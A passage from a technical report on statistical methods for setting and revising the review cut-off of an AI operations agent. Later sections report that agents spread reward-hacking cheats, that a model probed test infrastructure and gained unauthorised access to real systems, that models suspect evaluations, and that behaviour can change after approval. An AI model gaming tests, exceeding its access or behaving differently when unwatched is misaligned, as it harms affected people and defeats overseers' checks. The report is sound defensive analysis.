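where *n* is the number of labelled actions. The added 1 treats the next action as if it were harmful. With 10,000 labelled actions and a target of 38 harmful ones per 10,000, the cut-off can admit at most 37.

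The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next action is no higher than the target. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this expectation is an average over both the labelled sample and the next case. A company has only one sample, and the cut-off it gets from that sample may be too loose. For a target of 2%, 49 harmless outcomes with no harmful ones satisfy the formula, but a class of actions with a 5% harm rate would produce that result about 8% of the time.

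In one experiment, researchers used the method to limit the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed to 10%, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The measured rate averaged 9.87%, within the limit that the theory guarantees for the average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the rates were roughly normally distributed, they exceeded 10% in nearly half of the splits.

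The method also requires that a stricter setting never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. The condition holds if the agent's proposals stay the same and the company counts only harmful actions that run automatically. It can fail if the company counts all harm, because a stricter cut-off sends more work to reviewers, who may tire and approve harmful actions they would otherwise have caught.

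The labelled cases and the next case must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Drift breaks this assumption, so the company needs labels from after the change. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve the method but still requires exchangeability.

Researchers already apply these ideas to language models. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) scores an agent's completed runs and finds the thresholds whose corrected risk is below a target. It then chooses the most useful one, since a rule that sends everything to a person would be safe but pointless. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold for an AI judge. If the judge's uncertainty is above the threshold, it searches the web for more evidence, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the case for a person.

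### Adaptive conformal inference

Instead of approving one new cut-off, a company could let software adjust it after every outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets, which are ranges or lists of plausible answers. After a set misses the true answer, the next ones become wider. After a success, they become slightly narrower. The update is

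new setting = old setting + *step size* × (target error rate − error),

where the error is 1 for a miss and 0 for a success, and a lower setting is more cautious. With a target of 2%, it takes 49 successes to undo the effect of one miss.

The long-run error rate approaches the target however the data change, provided that the most cautious setting makes no errors. This guarantee puts little limit on the error rate in any particular week. With Gibbs and Candès's step size of 0.005 and a target of 2%, the average error after *T* outcomes is certain to be within about 197/*T* of the target. Guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target therefore takes 19,700 outcomes, or seven weeks of the company's labels.

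Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks and showed results for four on which a fixed setting clearly failed. For Fannie Mae, the fixed setting failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed close to its 90% target. However, they measured this over two-year windows, which could hide a bad month. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) found that standard online methods had difficulty recovering after an abrupt change in simulated data, and proposed a correction that adapts faster.

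A more basic safety problem is that this method moves the error rate toward the target even when the rate is already below it, although a risk limit is meant to be a maximum. If the company set a target of 2% for all the actions that run, the software would keep loosening the cut-off until 2% of those actions were harmful or no actions went to a person. That could mean up to 200 harmful actions a day, compared with 38 at launch.

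Related methods address some of the practical difficulties. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) handles systems that reveal outcomes only for the options they select, but it still meets its target only on average. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses continual adjustment to keep AI agents' long-run average loss at or below a target, but its method relaxes after safe actions and needs a safe fallback setting.

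| Method | Guarantee | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn then Test | With chosen confidence, every certified cut-off meets the limit | Independent cases from one distribution; candidates fixed in advance |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss on the next case is within the target, averaged over possible samples | Exchangeable cases; stricter settings never increase loss |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Long-run error rate approaches the target | Feedback after each decision; the most cautious setting makes no errors |

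Learn then Test or a betting test is best for approving a looser cut-off, because the company needs confidence in the specific cut-off it will use. Continual adjustment is safer if the software is only allowed to tighten the cut-off, but the method then loses its guarantee of reaching the target, and the cut-off can become steadily stricter.

### When adaptation fails silently

Some methods try to adapt without new labels. Like WATCH, they reweight the old labelled cases to match current inputs, then recalculate the threshold. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this on four classifiers that detect harmful prompts. The method gives a set of plausible labels for each prompt and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. It aims for 90% coverage, meaning 90% of the sets should contain the true label.

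The table shows coverage when the new inputs were harmful prompts that another model had reworded.

| Classifier | Before the change | After, without reweighting | After, with reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting did almost nothing for three of the four. To calculate the weights, Leong trained a simple model to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Each input was a list of 768 to 4,096 numbers, and there were only a few hundred examples, so the model could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore scored every old case as completely unlike the new ones, and they all got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

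The software gave no error message. The effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, was at its maximum of 300, which would normally suggest that the old data still represented the new inputs well. DeBERTa avoided this collapse on reworded prompts, but on prompts with suffixes designed to fool it, reweighting recovered only two percentage points.

On real jailbreak prompts, which try to get round a model's safeguards, compressing each input to 32 numbers raised coverage with reweighting from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both models. Leong measured this recovery only on the jailbreak prompts, so it may not occur with other changes.

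The test also went beyond the conditions the method's theory covers. All the old labelled prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the labels changed as well as the inputs, and Leong's version of the weighting was only approximate. But a deployed agent can change in the same way. Even perfect weights would then miss the same changes as the label-free monitors described earlier, and the company would still need new outcome labels to find the right cut-off.

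## Stopping repeated revisions from loosening the limit

A revision can pass a sound test and still leave the agent slightly less safe, because many tests allow a small loss. Suppose the company accepts any new version of the agent, monitor or cut-off that causes at most 10% more harm than the current version. After ten such revisions, harm could reach

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59

times its original level. For the operations agent, that means about 99 harmful actions a day instead of 38, although no single revision added more than nine.

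To prevent this, the company compares every revision with the originally approved standard, called the anchor, instead of with the latest version. With the same 10% margin, correct approvals can then never allow more than 1.1 times the original harm, or about 42 harmful actions a day, no matter how many revisions the company makes.

The risk limit of 0.02 already serves as a fixed reference point for individual actions, as long as each trial uses it directly. But it does little to control total harm, which could rise fivefold before the average risk of the actions that run reached 0.02, so total harm needs a separate reference point.

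Narrowing the margin would also slow the growth, but narrower margins take longer to test. Suppose the company knows the old harm rate exactly and wants an 80% chance of approving a revision that leaves the harm rate unchanged. With 400 labels a day, it would need more than a year to show with 95% confidence that harm had stayed within 10% of the old rate. A 25% margin takes about ten weeks to test, but ten revisions with that margin could multiply harm by 9.3.

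### When the baseline follows the drift

Harm can also rise gradually without any revision. Suppose it rises by 5% a month, and the company re-estimates its chart's baseline every month from the latest labels, so the chart compares each month with one that was only 5% better. A CUSUM designed to detect a doubling tends to rise only when harm is more than 44% above its baseline, so any alarms would mostly come from errors in the baseline, which is initially estimated from about 50 harmful actions. After two years, about 123 harmful actions would run each day, 3.2 times as many as at launch. If the company had kept the launch baseline, the same chart would have started rising after seven or eight months.

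The company may still need a new baseline after it accepts a change, but it can also compare each quarter's total with the launch rate. In 90 days, labellers audit 36,000 actions, which should include 144 harmful ones at the launch rate. If the rate hasn't changed, the chance of finding more than 180 is below 1 in 500. If harm rises by 5% a month, the expected count is about 180 in the second quarter and 208 in the third, so this comparison would probably reveal the increase within nine months.

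The comparison also depends on labellers keeping to the same standard. The company can check this every quarter by having them relabel old cases, as in an investigation.

Drift detectors that compare one recent period with another have a similar weakness. Lanotte's prototype compares success rates in the two most recent blocks of outcomes and signals when the rate has dropped by more than a fixed margin. With blocks of 500 outcomes and a margin of ten percentage points, for example, it would almost certainly miss a fall of one point per block, even if the success rate fell from 95% to 75% over 20 blocks. The detector plays no part in approvals, so a missed decline can't cause a bad approval, but it can leave a failing rule in force.

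### Bio-creep in medical software

Drug researchers have already faced the problem of repeated small losses. In a non-inferiority trial, a new drug passes if it is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. If each trial compares its new drug with the one that passed most recently, the drugs can gradually get worse, which researchers call bio-creep.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) investigated whether the same thing could happen to medical software. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting companies agree on a protocol with it in advance, then release any update that satisfied the protocol without asking again. The proposal did not specify what a protocol should require,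 so the paper compared several in simulations.

The simulated models classified patients as having a condition or not. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom a model classifies correctly, and specificity is the same share for patients without it. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 0.05 and at least one improved.

In one experiment, the proposals slowly declined. Each proposal lowered one measure by 0.025 and raised the other by 0.0125, and the measure that was lowered alternated from one proposal to the next. Each change was acceptable on its own, but two in a row lowered both measures by 0.0125. In another experiment, the proposals improved for 15 steps, then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives averages over 50 runs, with sensitivity listed before specificity.

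| What each update had to match | Declining proposals: updates approved | Final accuracy | Rising and falling proposals: updates approved | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 0 | 0.788 / 0.787 | 0 | 0.697 / 0.697 |
| Current model only | 8.9 | 0.715 / 0.719 | 2.7 | 0.801 / 0.801 |
| First model only | 1.2 | 0.779 / 0.778 | 42.4 | 0.749 / 0.749 |
| All earlier approvals | 1.0 | 0.778 / 0.781 | 1.9 | 0.799 / 0.799 |

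When successive proposals got worse, comparing each update only with the current model let both measures fall by about seven percentage points, more than the five-point drop allowed for any single update. Comparing each update with all earlier approved models kept both measures near 0.78. The researchers designed the proposals to produce bio-creep, so this experiment shows that it can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

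The policy that uses all earlier approvals tests a candidate against the oldest approved model first, then against each later one, and stops at the first failure. As with Learn then Test, the fixed order lets each comparison use the full error level.

### Where the protection has limits

Comparing updates only with the first model worked well against steady decline but badly when proposals rose and fell in quality. The first model in that experiment was poor, so nearly every proposal beat it. The policy approved 42 updates, including many that were worse than the model they replaced. Accuracy stayed above its starting level, but much of the improvement was lost.

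The operations company could make the same mistake. If an update cut harm from 38 to 19 actions a day, an anchor set at launch would still let a later revision raise harm to 42. The company should therefore lower the anchor after a certified improvement, but not after one good month, because an anchor based on luck would make the company reject sound revisions for years.

Matching all earlier approvals is also harder for an agent than for a medical test. Feng and colleagues considered software that only informs doctors, so they could run every old model on the same patients. The operations company can rerun old monitors on stored actions, but only one version of the agent acts at a time, so for the agent itself the company has to rely on the recorded launch rate or on tests from restored states.

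Even the protected policy failed when the ranking of the models changed over time. In this experiment, accuracy rose and fell in a regular cycle, and each proposal was worse than the current model on average. When the accuracy of all the models rose and fell together, the policy approved almost nothing. When their cycles were opposed, proposals looked better for part of each cycle, and the policy approved some of them. Both measures ended at about 0.63, compared with 0.77 with no updates. These final figures overstate the loss because they come from a single point in the cycle. The averages over the whole run were 0.69 with updates and 0.71 without.

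The researchers recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using such a policy. If an agent does risky maintenance at the end of each month, a looser cut-off could pass a trial in the first three weeks and fail in the fourth, so a trial should cover at least one full cycle of the agent's work.

Protecting against loosening also delays good updates. When developers retrained a simulated model on growing data, the policy that approved everything and the one that used all earlier approvals both reached a sensitivity of about 0.95. But over the whole run, sensitivity averaged 0.92 with the policy that approved everything and 0.83 with the other.

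### Dividing one error budget among many revisions

An anchor limits the total loss from correct approvals, but the company can also approve a bad revision by mistake after any trial. If it tests ten bad revisions at the 5% level, the chance of approving at least one is up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

An error budget sets the total probability of a wrong approval over the whole series. The company might choose 5% and work as follows:

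1. Before the first trial, set aside half the budget, 2.5%, as that trial's error level.
2. Before the second trial, set aside half of what remains, 1.25%.
3. Continue halving. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of any wrong approval stays within 5%, even if the trials influence one another.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes another division that gives trial *k* the total budget divided by *k*(*k* + 1). These shares also add to no more than 5%, but they shrink more slowly in the long run. The table shows how many harmless outcomes in a row each trial would need to certify a harm rate of at most 2%, using the exact single-look test from the previous section.

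| Trial | Halving | Outcomes needed | Dividing by *k*(*k* + 1) | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 183 | 2.5% | 183 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 217 | 0.83% | 237 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 320 | 0.17% | 317 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 492 | 0.045% | 381 |

With halving, the tenth trial's error level is about 500 times stricter than the first trial's, but the tenth trial needs only 2.7 times as much evidence. If the company knows it will run ten trials, it can give each an error level of 0.5%, and every trial will then need 263 harmless outcomes.

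A budget makes improvements much harder to approve when the company can't collect more evidence. Wu and colleagues considered a modest improvement, a candidate that beat the current version in 55% of paired comparisons, and allowed at most 512 comparisons per trial. They calculated that the chance of approving it was 23.6% in the first trial, 15.1% in the second, 4.6% in the tenth and 1.0% in the fortieth. The best possible test would raise the chance in the tenth trial to only 14.6%.

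They also prove that under certain conditions, including a limit on how strong the evidence from each trial can be, such a system eventually stops approving anything. The proof gives no useful estimate of when that would happen. Collecting more evidence in later trials can prevent the system from reaching that point.

### Budgets that refill

A policy can avoid using up its error allowance by limiting errors within a moving window instead of over the system's lifetime. The main protected policy in the bio-creep study does this with a fixed allowance. It uses part of the allowance on each new candidate and recovers that part once the candidate's tests are outside the window. In the simulations, the allowance was 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps.

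This guarantee is weaker than a lifetime one. A company that allows 0.05 expected bad approvals in each year-long window could have up to 0.5 over ten years. An infinitely long window would give a lifetime guarantee, but the policy would never recover any allowance it had used. Statisticians call the resulting loss of power "alpha-death", after the symbol for a test's error level.

The study's other protected policy gives back allowance only when a model proves better than the previous benchmark. If being about as good were enough, a developer could earn more allowance by switching back and forth between two models that are each acceptable replacements for the other. In the declining and the rising-and-falling experiments, this policy ended with almost the same accuracy as the window-based policy.

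Feng and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic policy they tested can control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updates. They suggest that experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle updates in between.

### Lanotte's lifetime guarantee

Lanotte applies the halving scheme to the revision procedure described in the previous section. The theorem limits the probability that the governor ever approves a rule whose true success rate, averaged over the cases in its trial, was below the required level. This limit also covers the separate requirement for protected cases.

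The limit holds no matter how the AI program generates its proposals, as long as the governor fixes the candidate and its share of the budget before seeing any trial outcomes. The governor allows only one candidate for each approved rule. If that candidate never passes, further revision requires another way to divide the budget.

No revision can go outside the preset ranges in Lanotte's procedure. This protection doesn't depend on probability, so it holds even if a statistical test has gone wrong.

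Lanotte tested a series of revisions on 100 simulated histories, each with four stages. Protected cases made up 30% of the total and had a required success rate of 0.90. Their simulated success rate fell from 0.99 in the first stage to 0.97, 0.80 and then 0.55. Other cases remained easy throughout.

One governor checked only the average and approved 4.8 revisions per history. In 27 of the 100 histories, it approved at least one revision while the protected success rate was below 0.90. Another governor also checked protected cases. It approved 2.7 revisions per history, none of them while the protected success rate was below 0.90.

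Both governors divided their error budgets the same way, so the difference came from the separate check. In the third stage, easy cases could keep the average near 0.94 even though a fifth of protected cases failed. An error budget limits the chance that a test gives a wrong result, but it doesn't protect against failures that no test checks for.

Neither governor violated the theorem's guarantee in any history. The guarantee covers only average success during a trial, and a trial can begin in a good stage and end in a bad one.

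### Why a budget must not restart unnoticed

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test on fresh data and limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement.

Their practical rules are mostly about bookkeeping. The system has to record each trial's share of the budget before revealing that trial's results, and failed or interrupted trials still use up their shares. The changes under review must not be able to affect the test, its data or the budget record. A software restart must not reset the trial count.

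They warn that restarting the budget without a separate justification loses the original lifetime guarantee. If a company renews a 5% budget this way every quarter for three years, the limit on the chance of a wrong approval rises to 12 × 5% = 60%. A company could do this by accident, for example by treating each new version of the agent as a new project.

This method can safely compare each candidate with the current version because the test requires an improvement. If every accepted change really improves the same fixed measure, small losses can't accumulate. The company can't use this approach to limit harm when it raises its cut-off, because letting more actions run without review will rarely reduce harm. It could require an improvement in total cost, including reviews, but would still need a fixed reference point for harm.

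Error budgets don't always prevent much damage. In simulations with 40 rounds of proposals, Wu and colleagues compared their error-budget method with a simpler one that tested every candidate at the 5% level. The simpler method accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, compared with 0.2% or less for the budgeted method. But nearly all the avoided mistakes were changes with no effect. When the available improvements were small, the budgeted method accepted about 0.3 good changes per run, compared with 1.3 for the simpler method. A budget is therefore easiest to justify when a wrong approval could do lasting damage.

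*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a similar budget for an agent that edits its own instructions and working limits while its language model stays fixed. The agent's old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and the software calculates a cautious lower estimate of the gain. It reduces this estimate further because an edit can change the situations the agent later meets. If the evidence is too weak or the budget has run out, the old version stays in use, possibly permanently.

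The edit passes if the cautious estimate is no more than a small tolerance below zero. If that tolerance is above zero, the test resembles the one that produced bio-creep, because each edit can be slightly worse than the version before it and still pass. The error budget doesn't prevent this, because every such approval would be correct under the rule.

Sengupta does not claim to have proved the whole system safe. The statistical methods have their own proofs, but these may not hold when the agent generates the edits and also influences the data used to judge them. Sengupta left this test out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so those experiments provide no evidence about it.

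### Automatic tightening without automatic loosening

A simpler safeguard is to let software tighten a threshold but never loosen it. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, build this rule into RiskGate, a system that monitors AI agents for drift, unequal treatment of different groups and suspicious sequences of actions. When these indicators worsen, RiskGate's Autopilot component can leave the thresholds alone, tighten them or stop the agent. Each threshold has a tightest permitted value. If Autopilot would need to tighten a threshold past that value and the agent is about to leave its safe range, Autopilot stops the agent.

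The tighten-only rule guards against attackers who try to get a threshold relaxed. RiskGate measures safety partly by how far drift is below its threshold, as a share of that threshold. If drift is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.10, the margin is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.20 increases the apparent margin to 60%, although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Another part of RiskGate learns which drift thresholds work best, and it penalises a needless block twice as heavily as a missed anomaly. That favours looser thresholds, so the rule needs to apply there too.

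The drawback is that mistaken alarms can repeatedly make the limit stricter. Suppose the operations company's software lowers the cut-off by a fifth after every alarm. After four alarms, the cut-off has fallen from 0.02 to 0.0082, and reviewers get more than 1,000 actions a day instead of 500. If harm was 10% more common at launch than the scores predicted, the guaranteed average time between alarms is only about 12 weeks, so four alarms could occur within a year even if nothing had changed since launch.

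Strict thresholds can also produce evidence that seems to justify them. Marín and Chaudhary describe a loop in which a group with little data gets stricter thresholds, which block more actions. The system records these blocked actions as further anomalies, so the thresholds stay strict. The extra reviews could also tire the operations agent's reviewers.

In RiskGate, only a human operator can undo excessive tightening. Marín and Chaudhary prove that Autopilot always has a permitted action, but the guarantee is weak because stopping the agent always counts as one. They have not yet measured how well the system works in practice or how quickly over-restriction builds up.

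### A combined rule for the operations agent

The operations company needs several of these protections, because each leaves a gap that another can fill. The settings below are examples.

| Part | Setting | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | At most 2% of newly admitted actions and 2% of protected actions may be harmful; total harm is compared every quarter with the launch rate of 0.4% | Small losses adding up; a baseline that follows slow drift |
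| Outer bounds | The cut-off must stay between 0.005 and 0.03 | A large change caused by a faulty test or repeated false alarms |
| Error budget | A 5% total chance of wrongly loosening the cut-off each year, divided into four shares of 1.25%; failed trials use up a share | Repeating trials until one passes by luck |
| Expiry date | A looser cut-off returns to 0.02 after six months unless it passes a new trial; a tighter one goes to a person for a decision after one month | An approval that outlasts its evidence; temporary tightening that becomes permanent |
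| Full review | Every year, or earlier if the budget runs out | Revisions coming to a permanent halt; growing over-restriction; an unnoticed restart of the budget |

Suppose the odds of harm have halved and the company wants to raise the cut-off from 0.02 to 0.025. The trial uses the first share of the budget, 1.25%. As in the previous section, it needs about 2,000 labels from the newly admitted actions, which take about four weeks to collect. Protected actions must pass their own test during the same period. If harm rates stay steady during the trial, each test can use the full 1.25%, because a bad revision would have to pass a test it should fail to be adopted.

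If both tests succeed, the cut-off rises to 0.025 for six months. Renewing it after that uses the second share of the budget. If the company also tries to raise the cut-off to 0.03 and fails, it has one share left for the year. It can still lower the cut-off at any time, because the budget applies only to loosening.

The outer bounds matter most when the other checks share a fault. In an earlier example, a company that treated approvals as proof of safety raised its cut-off to 0.147. If the same faulty labels also entered the trials, every test might pass, but the upper bound would still stop the cut-off at 0.03. The lower bound would keep repeated false alarms from pushing it below 0.005. If even 0.005 seems too loose, a person has to decide whether to pause the agent.

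The quarterly comparison is separate from the approval trials. If labellers find more than 180 harmful actions in 90 days, the company stops loosening the cut-off and investigates, even if every recent revision passed its trial. The extra harm may come from the agent or its tasks rather than the cut-off.

A full review can set a new anchor and start a new error budget, so repeated reviews can also loosen the limit. With an error budget of 5% each year, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten years can reach 40% if the years are independent. If each review accepts 10% more harm than the last, ten reviews again raise the accepted harm to 2.59 times the original amount. Reviewers should therefore see the launch figures beside the current ones at each review, along with the total change since launch.

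## When logged outcomes are not enough to decide

The operations agent carries out about 38 harmful actions a day, often enough for the company to count them. The company may care more about a kind of harm that has never happened. Suppose the agent could wipe the customer database and its backups, at a loss of 2 million. Review still costs 2, so the highest acceptable probability of this disaster is 2/2,000,000, or one in a million per action.

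### Harm too rare to count

After *n* independent actions without a disaster, the exact test described earlier gives a 95% upper bound *p* on its probability, where (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05. This is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A thousand clean actions are therefore consistent with a true probability as high as 3 in 1,000.

The company needs three million clean actions to support a limit of one in a million. The time this takes depends on which actions it can count.

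| Cases the company can count | Cases a day | Time to reach three million |
|---|---|---|
| All actions that run, if nobody could miss the harm | 9,500 | 10 months |
| Audited actions, if only a careful labeller would find the harm | 400 | 20 years |
| Permission changes, if no other action could cause the harm | 95 | 86 years |

A single disaster along the way raises the requirement to about 4.7 million actions.

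A clean log is too short to settle the question if 3 divided by the number of comparable cases is above the limit. Cases from before a major update are not comparable. If the company replaces the agent's model every two months, it logs at most 570,000 actions per model, which can support a limit no stricter than about five in a million. Even a true probability of one in a million would mean three or four wiped databases a year, so the company may well want a stricter limit, which would take even longer to support.

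### What near misses and severity models add

A near miss is an action that would have caused the disaster if a last safeguard had not stopped it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes one that happened during a hacking test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure. This set off a security alert but caused no damage or leak.

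Near misses are more common than disasters, so a company can estimate their rate sooner. It can then multiply two probabilities:

P(disaster) = P(attempt) × P(safeguard fails, given an attempt).

Suppose the log shows nine blocked attempts to delete the database in 90 days, or 855,000 actions. The 95% upper bound on the attempt rate is about 18 per million actions. Engineers then stage 299 such attempts in a copy of the system, and the safeguard stops them all, so its failure rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence. Together, the two bounds limit the probability of disaster to about 0.18 per million actions, with at least 90% confidence. Supporting the same bound from the log alone would require more than three and a half years without a disaster.

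The calculation assumes that the staged attempts resemble real ones. An agent that has an administrator's password may be more likely to attempt the deletion and to get past the safeguard. If the safeguard fails in 10% of real attempts, the bound becomes 1.8 in a million, which is too high. The calculation also assumes that the log contains every attempt. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If the log similarly misses attempts, the calculation can't give an upper bound on disasters.

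A severity model uses smaller losses to estimate the chance of a very large one. A common choice is a power law, in which the probability of a loss above *x* is

P(loss > *x*) = P(loss > *u*) × (*u*/*x*)*ᵃ*,

where *u* is a loss that happens often enough to count and *a* describes how quickly larger losses become rarer. Suppose 25 of 250,000 actions cost more than 1,000 each, and the best estimate of *a* is 1. The probability of a loss above 2 million is then 1/10,000 × 1/2,000, or one in 20 million. But with only 25 losses, *a* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4, which puts the answer between one in a million and one in 400 million.

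The model also assumes that large losses come from the same process as small ones, but wiping a database and its backups is unlikely to have the same causes as misfiling a document. When the company can identify a possible disaster in advance, it is better to remove the agent's ability to cause it. For example, the company can keep backups where the agent's credentials don't work, which engineers can test in an afternoon.

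### Behaviour that changes after approval

More data doesn't help if the agent's behaviour can depend on whether the company is still checking. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies an adversary who can influence an agent but waits until the agent is approved to interfere. The adversary may be an outsider, so the agent need not be deceptive. Until approval, the agent's record has exactly the same statistical properties as a safe agent's record, so no test can tell them apart.

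Suppose approval is final and nobody checks the next *H* actions. Singh proves that the expected number of extra harmful actions can reach at least

*H* × (*v* − *p*) × (probability that a safe agent passes),

where *p* is the safe harm rate and *v* is the rate under interference. For a month of 285,000 actions, with *p* = 0.4%, *v* = 2% and a 95% chance that a safe agent passes, this comes to about 4,330. A stricter test can't reduce the figure if it still passes 95% of safe agents. This is a sharper version of the earlier point that a trial certifies only the period it covers.

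The company gets more protection if it keeps monitoring and can revoke its approval. Singh's monitor works like many bettors, each betting on a different harm rate above a reference rate. It permanently stops the agent when the bettors' average wealth reaches a limit. With a reference rate of 0.4%, 12,000 labels a month and a 5% chance of wrongly stopping a safe agent, it would stop the operations agent by the time the month's audit sample contained 81 harmful actions, compared with the 48 predicted. This holds for any pattern of behaviour, even if an adversary knows the monitor's rule.

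Singh tested the monitor against such an adversary in 48 simulated banking deployments of 24 tasks each. Security violations fell from an average of 12.00 per deployment to 3.81. Part of this reduction came from the monitor stopping 45 of the deployments, which cut the average number of tasks to about 12. A monitor designed for a single harm rate allowed an average of 4.71 violations. Neither monitor stopped any of the 48 deployments that had no interference.

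Revocation can't undo harm that happens before the alarm. The 33 extra harmful actions in the audit sample would represent about 780 among all the actions that run, and even one database wipe would be too many. The guarantee also depends on trustworthy outcome labels and a permanent stop. If the company investigates and then restarts the agent with a fresh monitor, it allows the same number of extra harmful actions again.

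### Models that suspect a test

Staged safety tests have a related weakness, which is that the model may suspect it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

This figure weakens the inference from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour at work, though it doesn't show that suspicion made the model behave better. Singh cites research in which models' stated awareness of a test had little effect on their behaviour. To judge how much weaker the inference is, one would also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If the two rates are similar, suspicion can't explain much of a difference in behaviour between the two settings.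 Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its own limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

The problem may be growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Logs of real work have an advantage here because nobody has to stage anything. The company should draw its audit sample at random after the actions have run, so nothing about an action reveals whether a labeller will examine it. It should also look for signs that oversight changes behaviour, as in the earlier experiment where the agent's prompt announced the gate. If behaviour depends on oversight, the company needs safeguards that work however the agent behaves, such as restricted credentials, and it needs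 to keep auditing after approval.

### Harm that spreads between agents

The 3/*n* rule treats each action as separate evidence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail badly when agents see one another's work. The experiments gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so agents could pass it only by breaking the rules. In the main experiments, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% of those that saw only honest work.

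Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. Someone who applied the 3/*n* rule to the second problem alone would put the cheating rate below 0.1%.

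These results come from programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments show that a company can't assume its agents' actions are independent, but for these reasons they don't predict how often cheating would spread among a particular company's agents.

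### How clustering shrinks the sample

When actions come in clusters, such as teams of agents, the usual correction is

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of audited actions per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster. Suppose the daily 400 labels come from 20 teams, with 20 from each, and *ρ* is 0.05. (This value is an assumption, since Vaid doesn't report one.) The 400 labels are then worth about 205 independent ones.

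If labels from the same team stay correlated all month, each cluster contains 600 labels, and the month's 12,000 labels provide about as much information as 388 independent ones. More labels from the same teams would hardly help, because the effective sample size for 20 teams cannot exceed 20/0.05 = 400. If none of the labeled actions were harmful, the 3/*n* bound would be roughly 0.8% instead of 0.025%. The company would learn more by auditing fewer actions from each of many more teams.

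The daily counts alone allow a rough check of whether harmful actions are independent. If they are, and they average 1.6 a day in the audit sample, the variance of the daily counts should also be about 1.6. A variance of 3.2 over a long period without drift would suggest that the labels provide about as much information as half as many independent labels. This check can miss clusters that last for weeks, so the company should also compare teams, customers and types of task.

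Real incidents can be highly clustered. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The average rate was about one in 120 million, but all four cases came from tests built by a single partner, where a configuration mistake had connected the model to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, where internet access was deliberate, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. An average over hundreds of millions of transcripts is a poor guide to the risk in such a setting.

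The same problem limits what a company can learn by pooling its agents' logs. Fifty operations agents would produce three million actions in about a week, but if they share a model, one fault could affect them all. For teams of agents, the company also needs tests in which agents can see one another's graded work, as Vaid recommends.

### Clean records and limited ability

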